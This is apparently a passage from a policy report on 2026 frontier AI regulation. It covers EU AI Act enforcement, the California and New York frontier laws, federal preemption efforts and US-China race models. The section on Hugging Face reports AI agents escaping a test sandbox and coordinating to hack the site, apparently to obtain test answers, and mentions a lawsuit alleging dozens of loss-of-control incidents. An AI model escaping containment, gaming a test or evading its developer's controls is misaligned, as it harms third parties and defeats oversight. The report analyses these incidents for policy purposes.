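The EU's capacity to enforce the Act is more doubtful. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began, or about one for each company that received a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU can also call on other bodies, such as its cybersecurity agency, which was testing leading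 models from Anthropic and OpenAI in September. But the most demanding duties still rely on what developers declare about themselves, as an open letter to EU leaders complained in November.

The EU's written rules for frontier models are among the strictest anywhere, although the American government has so far acted more harshly, by making Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The Code resembles what leading developers were already doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities before it existed, which made it easier to sign, much as the 1988 Basel standard was easy for banks that already held nearly enough capital. This also makes the Brussels effect hard to detect, because a developer that tests its models worldwide might have done so without the Act.

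It is also hard to tell whether other governments are copying Europe. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also bases safety duties on a computing threshold, though its threshold is ten times as high, and California's law on frontier models has much in common with the Code. The EU may have influenced both laws, but lawmakers could also have drawn on the companies' frameworks or on earlier American proposals.

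European consumers can't easily move away, so a developer that wants to sell to them can't avoid the Act by moving its offices. If the developer trains a model outside Europe, the Act applies only if it later sells the model in Europe.

### Selling a separate European version

Whether a separate product is too expensive, which is the last condition, varies between the Act's duties. A European measure spreads if keeping a separate European version would cost a developer more than the profit it would lose by applying the measure everywhere.

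Suppose a developer removes dangerous biology papers from its training data to satisfy the AI Office. Training a second model with the papers for customers outside Europe might cost €500 million. If the papers would add only €50 million to profits there, the developer will sell the first model everywhere. Now suppose the developer instead satisfies the AI Office with a filter that blocks some questions. Switching the filter off outside Europe might cost €1 million, so if that would also add €50 million to profits, the developer will use the filter only in Europe.

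| Measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy |
| Changing the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Not the knowledge gained, but it can release the model elsewhere before the tests finish |
| Filters and limits on use | Easily, by customer location |
| Delaying release | Easily |

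Security measures and changes to the model itself are therefore the most likely to spread beyond Europe. They also matter a lot for catastrophic risk, since a stolen model could cause harm anywhere. Delay accounts for much of the effect in the race models, but it is the least likely to spread, because a developer that waits three months to release in Europe can still compete at full speed elsewhere.

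A test done for Europe may still help other countries if it shows that a model is dangerous, because the developer could face lawsuits or public anger for knowingly releasing that model elsewhere. But the developer would have to finish the test before releasing the model in those countries.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use a model for its own research before selling it, or without ever selling it. In Gan's race model, all the danger comes from such research. The Commission says developers must start assessing and reducing risks when a large training run begins and continue until they retire the model. If that is right, the Act covers a model months before release.

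Lawyers disagree about whether the text supports this. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing a product on the market, and that experts have yet to agree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. The Act's recitals explain the law but aren't binding on their own. One recital exempts models used purely for internal processes, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

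Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, uses it to speed up its own research and releases it in Europe in July. The Commission has a fairly good argument that the lab should have assessed the model's risks in January, because the model reached the market. If the lab uses the model only internally and sells Europeans a weaker one, that argument is much harder to make. The lab could be taking the greatest risks in the industry while complying with every European duty on the product it sells.

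Enforcement would also be difficult. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market has no effect if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that after an incident a company can say it has shut down the model and is using another. A fine could still hurt the company. People familiar with the planned investigations say the summer's incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accept that theory, the Act will cover much more of the race than a rule about products would; otherwise, the EU will need a new law to regulate internal use.

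### Comply, evade or withdraw

Companies' actual responses give some idea of which conditions hold. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats regulation as a game between governments and companies. In this game, a company first chooses whether to comply with a new rule or evade it. If it evades the rule, the government chooses whether to tolerate that or enforce more widely, and the company may then withdraw from the market.

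Most leading Western developers have at least promised to comply. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", and that the first list had no Chinese companies. The current list still has none of the leading Chinese developers.

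Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The refusal is legal, and Meta still has to meet the Act's duties if it sells a covered model in Europe. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Since these are reasons to sign apart from safety, the list of signatories is better evidence that developers want to stay in Europe than that they have become more careful.

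Evasion is harder to count because companies don't announce it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can still engage in regulatory arbitrage even though the Act applies to foreign developers. The research exemption is an obvious candidate, and so is the computing threshold, since a developer could train a model just below it. Using either would not necessarily be illegal. OpenAI's missing report on RubyGems could be a breach, although no public evidence shows whether the company left it out deliberately.

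None of the best-known companies has left Europe entirely, but several have delayed products there or kept them out.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly privacy |
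| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

In an early essay on the problem, Fritz and Giardini cite Meta's and Apple's decisions as signs that the AI market is breaking up. Both companies had reasons to blame regulation, and some products might have arrived late anyway because of translation or limited computing capacity. All four cases began before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they don't show that those duties keep products out of Europe.

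Delayed European launches show that companies can practically treat Europe separately. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple changed its iPhones worldwide because a second production line would have been expensive. A software company, by contrast, can block European users by location and let them in later. Users elsewhere got Bard four months earlier, and the European delay gave them no additional protection.

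Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect is unlikely in the short to medium term because governments treat AI as a matter of economic and national security. They expect countries to insist on their own rules on the issues that matter most to them and cooperate selectively on others. This objection is weaker against Siegmann and Anderljung's narrower claim that parts of the EU's rules will spread. Developers have good reasons to use one set of security measures and tests worldwide, but few reasons to extend European delays or usage limits to customers outside Europe.

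### The Digital Omnibus

The EU was loosening some of its own rules while it tried to influence rules abroad. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems would have applied. It postponed the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028.

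The official reasons were mostly administrative. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain that the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies meant to supervise those systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They say the changes do not reduce protection. The delays were real, and a company would have struggled to follow standards that did not yet exist.

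But late standards don't explain everything in the amendment. From February 2025 companies had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough, but the amendment requires only that they take measures to support this. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, is therefore slightly too generous in concluding that nothing already in force was rolled back. Lawmakers justified the weaker duty by citing the burden on smaller companies. They also extended some concessions for small businesses to mid-sized ones, which they praised for growth and innovation.

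Competition with the United States and China was prominent in the debate that led to the amendment. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind both countries in technology, partly because of its regulation. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris, and the Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability the same week. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed pausing the rules for high-risk systems.

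This looks like regulatory competition, although it is hard to say how much foreign rivals contributed and how much the missing standards did. The companies had also asked to pause the duties for general-purpose models, and the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. But the Commission began applying those duties on schedule in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers over systems that developers build on their own models, which leaves national regulators in the EU less room to reach different conclusions.

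Most of the amendment's relief went to companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European, rather than to frontier developers. This suggests that fear of losing frontier developers did not drive the amendment. Those developers may have received less relief because they are mostly American and can't easily do without European customers, so strict rules for them do relatively little harm to European industry. The incidents of 2026 also made it politically harder to relax those rules. The Commission could still ease the pressure on frontier developers without changing the law, for example by investigating slowly or accepting weak promises instead of imposing a fine.

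## The American states and Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are nearby. Moving to another state would be much easier for these companies than leaving the country, because they would keep their chips, investors and customers. If strict rules drive frontier developers away, it should happen first between American states. The national government can also replace the states' rules with a common one, while no government can do that for the world.

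### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as the first American law specifically about the safety of frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must:

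- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model
- send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months
- report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger

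A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. The state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

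New York's RAISE Act started out much stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The law firm Cooley compares the versions in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE, original version | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Compute spending above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
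| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Its own protections for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |

New York dropped the audit and the ban on risky releases, the two parts that could have stopped a developer from doing something dangerous. But by copying California, it also added a requirement for quarterly summaries of internal risks and lowered the threshold for critical harm from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

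New York also kept some rules of its own. From January 2027, large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help fund it. The office can add reporting requirements without a new law, a power that California's regulator lacks.

### Why the modest bills passed

Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, writing for an association of privacy professionals, also attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. California's law had undergone similar changes. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual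 harm.

The same thing happened in other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with a proposal by Anthropic, the EU's Code of Practice, and a set of international commitments. The most demanding bill was SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on cloud companies and auditors. None of the later bills includes the shutdown requirement. The bills that became law mostly require what leading developers were already doing.

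CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" that led New York and Massachusetts to move their own bills towards it. Illinois is an exception. Its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation, a requirement that California and New York had both removed from their bills.

The states converged on a modest standard because the same industry lobbied all of them and each new bill had an existing law to copy. They don't appear to have undercut one another to attract developers. New York ended up slightly stricter than California on deadlines and repeat penalties, and Hochul said she wanted a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. But New York gave up its strongest provisions to reach that common standard, so this wasn't much of a race to the top either. Adopting even this standard is a step up for a state with no frontier law.

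The states copied each other's AI laws before anyone had results, although CSIS calls them "laboratories of democracy". New York adopted California's definitions less than three months after SB 53 took effect, and California's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 2027. The states tested which bills could survive lobbying, which is useful to someone drafting a federal law but provides little evidence about which rules make AI safer.

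California has also limited local experiments in AI regulation. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so San Francisco could not regulate that risk the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research.

### Whether developers left

No frontier developer is known to have left California because of SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) records OpenAI's promise to stay, but this is weak evidence because the promise was part of the restructuring deal. Elon Musk said in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he was objecting to a California law about schools.

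Developers had little reason to move. Complying with SB 53 costs little for a company that already publishes safety documents, and moving would not necessarily end the duty to comply. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a Texas developer that serves New Yorkers has to follow it. SB 53 is less clear because it does not state where it applies, and California courts usually presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

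New York has about 6 per cent of the country's population. If a company with $500 million in annual American sales made 6 per cent of them in New York, it would lose $30 million a year in sales by leaving, ten times the maximum penalty for a repeat violation. A much stricter law would be a better test of whether developers move, but no state has passed one.

Some companies have asked for more regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, while several technology trade groups opposed it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI had just disclosed a serious incident, and a stricter law would make its competitors disclose theirs. German carmakers had a similar reason to support stricter emission standards in Europe.

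### The attempts at one federal rule

The Trump administration wants one light national rule. Its main argument is that developers can't follow dozens of different state laws and still compete with China. Better arguments for a federal rule are that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border and that people in other states can't vote for the California legislators who wrote SB 53. States also lack access to classified information and have few people who can test a frontier model.

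The argument about cost is weak for frontier safety laws, because only California, New York and Illinois had passed them by mid-2026, and the three laws are very similar. A company facing conflicting state rules on hiring software has a much better case for a federal override than OpenAI does.

The main argument against an override is that Congress might remove the state laws without replacing them with anything as strong. It also matters whether a federal rule sets a floor, as the Basel agreements did for bank capital, or a ceiling. A floor would bind every American developer and still let states add to it. A ceiling would leave only the federal government to correct its own mistakes.

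Most of the attempts so far have been closer to ceilings:

1. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.
2. That autumn, supporters tried to put an override in the yearly defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left it out.
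3. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also quotes its complaint about "50 discordant" state standards. The order threatened to withhold some federal funding, but only Congress or a court can set a state law aside.
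4. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and, according to CSIS, replace them with duties built on the same core as the state laws.
5. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

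None of these proposals had overridden SB 53 or RAISE by early December 2026. The two 2026 drafts differ from the moratorium because they would replace state rules with federal ones. The idea of independent verification organisations in the Great American AI Act also comes from Virginia and Connecticut. The states gave Congress more ideas to borrow, but if it passed the Act, it would again be copying a rule before anyone knew how well it worked.

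### What Washington did in 2026

While it was arguing for light rules, the administration took the harshest action any government had taken against a frontier developer. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring a government review before such models were released. Its June executive order called for only a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models before release. Lawfare puts the period at up to 30 days in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

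On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both, presumably because it couldn't check every user's citizenship, and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues the result works like a licensing system, although the June order says it creates no licensing requirement. This may help explain why Anthropic's draft bill would make the government go to court before blocking a model.

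There are no good public figures on whether rivals gained customers while the models were unavailable. Judging by the race models, the effect was probably small. If losing 19 days had delayed Anthropic's research by the same amount, its chance of winning a three-way race would have fallen from 33.3 to about 32.3 per cent under Gan's fitted values. But the directive seems to have interrupted sales more than research. The longer-term harm may be that foreign customers now know that Washington can cut them off without warning. Anthropic did not relocate, and an export control would have made relocating harder.

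The administration returned to voluntary measures in the autumn. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
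2. a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Under Gan's model, the Accord would help little because it doesn't address speed.

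The third layer is roughly what New York had removed from RAISE six months earlier, so the voluntary federal agreement calls for an audit that the binding state law doesn't require. State law could still make the audit enforceable, because California can fine a developer that includes it in the framework it must publish under SB 53 and then skips it. A developer can avoid this by leaving the audit out of its framework.

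### The attack on Hugging Face

The Accord includes a promise that models will not hack other companies' systems, because several models had done so that summer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the researchers had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access.

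The agents found an unknown vulnerability, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the breach and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes.

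SB 53 is meant partly to inform the government about events like this, but in August an official from California's emergency office told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition would be especially hard to meet here, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

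New York and Illinois use the same definition. RAISE was not yet in force, but if all three laws had applied that July, OpenAI could have made the same argument to each state. The quarterly summaries of internal risk might have been more useful, because they cover unreleased models. However, a developer has to send a summary only if it has made an assessment, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can encourage companies to assess less.

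### Landau's case for duplicate agencies

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping agencies, which government reformers usually treat as waste, can make government more reliable. He pointed out that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding duplicates, since the system then fails only if every duplicate fails. He saw American federalism and the separation of powers as examples of the same principle.

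Landau's argument requires that the duplicates fail independently and that each can do the job if another doesn't. As in the earlier example of three regulators, extra reviews add nothing when the reviewers all make the same errors. The three states nearly meet that description on incident reporting, because a danger outside California's definition is also outside the other two.

CSIS traces the similarities between state laws and Europe's Code to a small group of experts, companies and campaigners who worked on many of them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of Europe's Code. Such people spread their blind spots as well as good ideas from one government to another. Europe's Code does at least define incidents differently, and its definition includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

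Making state laws uniform can repeat one law's flaws in the others, a drawback missing from the argument about compliance. All three states have the same gap because they define an incident the same way, and sharing that definition saves developers almost nothing. Sharing the duty to publish a framework does save them money and probably loses little. New York's new office could close the gap in its own state by using its power to require further reports, which would give California a better rule to copy.

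### California as a second enforcer

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took another legal route. He opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, the day after the company signed the Accord (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

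The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and of creating a public nuisance. It relies on laws much older than frontier AI rather than on SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The court has not ruled on these claims.

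According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. At least 50 would have stayed unknown to the public if California had accepted that its AI law didn't apply. This is fairly good evidence for Landau. The attorney general could act where the emergency office couldn't because he had different laws and powers, which a fourth copy of SB 53 would not have provided.

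The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be at most $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled, and a million people would bring the maximum to $5 billion. A court order could matter more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to test its models more safely before any release. SB 53 can't require that, and the EU may not have the power to. OpenAI would have to obey the order wherever it sells its models, so a single state could change its testing for everyone.

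At least eight other states sued OpenAI before California's suit, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes one suit that also names Sam Altman. These cases might make chatbots safer for children, but they are not a second check on experiments inside the laboratory, so counting every state that has sued would exaggerate the duplication.

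### What duplication costs

Complying with both California's and New York's rules is not very expensive. Both states accept a single document, such as the system card that developers already publish with a new model. Though their deadlines differ, a developer that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours meets both. Each state can also accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict, and must withdraw that permission if the standard weakens. This is close to what Landau had in mind, since the state's rule applies again when the federal one fails.

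Real contradictions are more likely between Washington and other governments. While the June directive was in force, Anthropic presumably could not have let European officials test Mythos, even if the AI Act had required it. SB 53 avoids some conflicts with Washington by letting developers redact information to protect national security and by not applying where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

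Duplication can also make each agency less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, partly because each guard may rely on the others. Similarly, a state might ignore a warning because it assumes that Washington has seen it. No public evidence suggests that this happened with Hugging Face, where the states' shared definition is enough to explain what happened. But such neglect becomes more likely as more agencies receive the same reports.

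The larger limit is that California, New York, Illinois and the federal government are mostly watching the same few companies. They may notice more of what OpenAI does wrong, but they don't regulate more of the companies in the race. The suit may even restrain only one competitor. If a court makes OpenAI slow its testing while Anthropic, Google and Meta continue as before, the result is closer to Gan's scenario with one restrained laboratory than to a common rule.

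State lawmakers seem to recognise this. In September the sponsors of frontier bills in California and New York, with a colleague from Illinois, called on the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that outsiders would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Unlike SB 53, RAISE or the Accord, the framework would deal with speed. But joining would be voluntary, and a developer that stayed out could gain on those that joined.

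## The United States and China

California could sue OpenAI, and Washington could make Anthropic withdraw two models, because both companies operate under American law. Neither the United States nor China has that power over the other's developers. Developers in both countries have a large home market to fall back on, and American chip controls slow Chinese developers but don't make them follow American safety rules. A rule can bind developers in both countries only if both governments choose to adopt it.

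### What China requires of developers

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to register AI services that could influence public opinion and to assess their security before launch. In practice, registration works as approval, because the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, can refuse it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

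A technical standard from 2024 describes the tests. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and leaks of personal data. At least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it shouldn't answer, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer.

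The regulator enforces these rules by keeping products off the market. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, some of them unregistered.

China's rules on catastrophic risk are newer and mostly voluntary. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, describes two of them. One is a framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee, with a separate tier for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. The other, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, calls for testing extreme-risk abilities before release. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute, not a regulator, so its framework binds only developers that adopt it.

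### Whether China is the permissive side

For a company launching a chatbot, China is stricter than the United States, where no law requires approval before release. But a race to the frontier depends on more than how chatbots are launched. A model that handles every political question acceptably could still help someone make a pathogen. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a laboratory that uses a new model only for its own research. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and registering a chatbot in China doesn't control what people abroad do with a downloaded copy.

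China's binding law on catastrophic risk is probably laxer than the European Union's and may be laxer than California's. It is harder to compare with US federal law, because the federal government also relies mostly on voluntary measures. In both countries, written law is a poor guide to what the government will do. Beijing ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal, and Washington used export controls against Anthropic, though neither had a law on frontier safety.

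Light rules would matter more if the Chinese government were determined to reach superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that the government does not yet appear to be. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A shortage of chips is currently the main constraint on such companies.

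### The argument that a country regulating alone loses

American politicians and AI companies often say that strict rules at home would let China win the AI race. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that America must take "decisive action" to win, though he also asked the committee to deal with the risks. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for using it.

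The case against regulating alone needs four premises:

1. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
2. The rival doesn't slow down too.
3. Being ahead brings lasting power.
4. A victory for the rival would be worse than the added danger of going faster.

The law professor Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, disputes most of this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and accepts its goal of national security, but argues that deregulation doesn't achieve it.

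Abiri's first reply is that leads in AI don't last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Giving up safety rules for such a short-lived advantage would be a mistake. However, a short lead could be enough if the leader can use it to do something decisive, such as speeding up its own research with AI.

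He also argues that good regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, which pushed carmakers towards better technology. That evidence applies poorly to a rule requiring three months of testing, because the testing takes that long however well officials design the rule. It applies better to rules on security or documentation.

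Abiri's strongest point is that deregulation also endangers the country that wins the race. Deregulation makes propaganda and cyberattacks easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build after that, and in the long run it encourages governments to deploy systems they can't control. His argument therefore undermines the fourth premise even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be very bad.

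### How long a leader can afford to slow down

The second premise can be wrong even if China never restrains its own developers, because a follower that learns from the leader has less to learn when the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the race model described earlier to two countries. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying, which closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. If *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts, then

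time to catch up ÷ current lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower gets 80 per cent of its progress from copying. Then *u* is 4, the ratio is about 2, and the follower needs twelve months to catch up, compared with six if it copied nothing. Gan's main scenario uses almost the same numbers, which come from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements of China.

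In that scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It drops to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and keeps doing safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause for twelve months. A pause by the leader alone therefore reduces the risk almost as much as a joint pause of the same length. But this result depends on the generous assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country reaches the final level of capability. If the follower's development stays dangerous after that, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the probability at 79 per cent.

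The kind of rule matters as much as its strictness:

| Rule in the leading country only | Global probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None, both countries race | 80% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% |
| Research may use only models from some months earlier | 87% |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% |

The last two rules make the leader's development safer but raise the global risk. They slow the leader late, when its models are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up at a dangerous stage. A government that judged these rules only by their effect at home would choose badly. People who warn against one country regulating alone are right about rules like these, but the table does not support having no rules at all.

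### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues question the fourth premise with a different model. In it, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys, and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, where *C* can be larger than 1. The result also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

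A simplified version with two equal states shows why *C* matters so much. In this version, the loser gets nothing and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A state therefore gains nothing by cheating if *C* is above about 2.3, that is, if a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser still gets 0.3, because it shares in some of the benefits, the threshold falls to 1.3. If the loser gets nothing but the risk of racing is 5 per cent instead of 15, the threshold rises to 9.

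In this simplified version, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, even when *C* is very high, because the rival's racing has already created the risk and pausing would only guarantee defeat. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of "Trust", in which mutual restraint is stable but each side has to believe the other will pause. Their full model also includes a world in which both sides pause whatever the other does, and one in which the leader wants to pause while the laggard sees a last chance to overtake.

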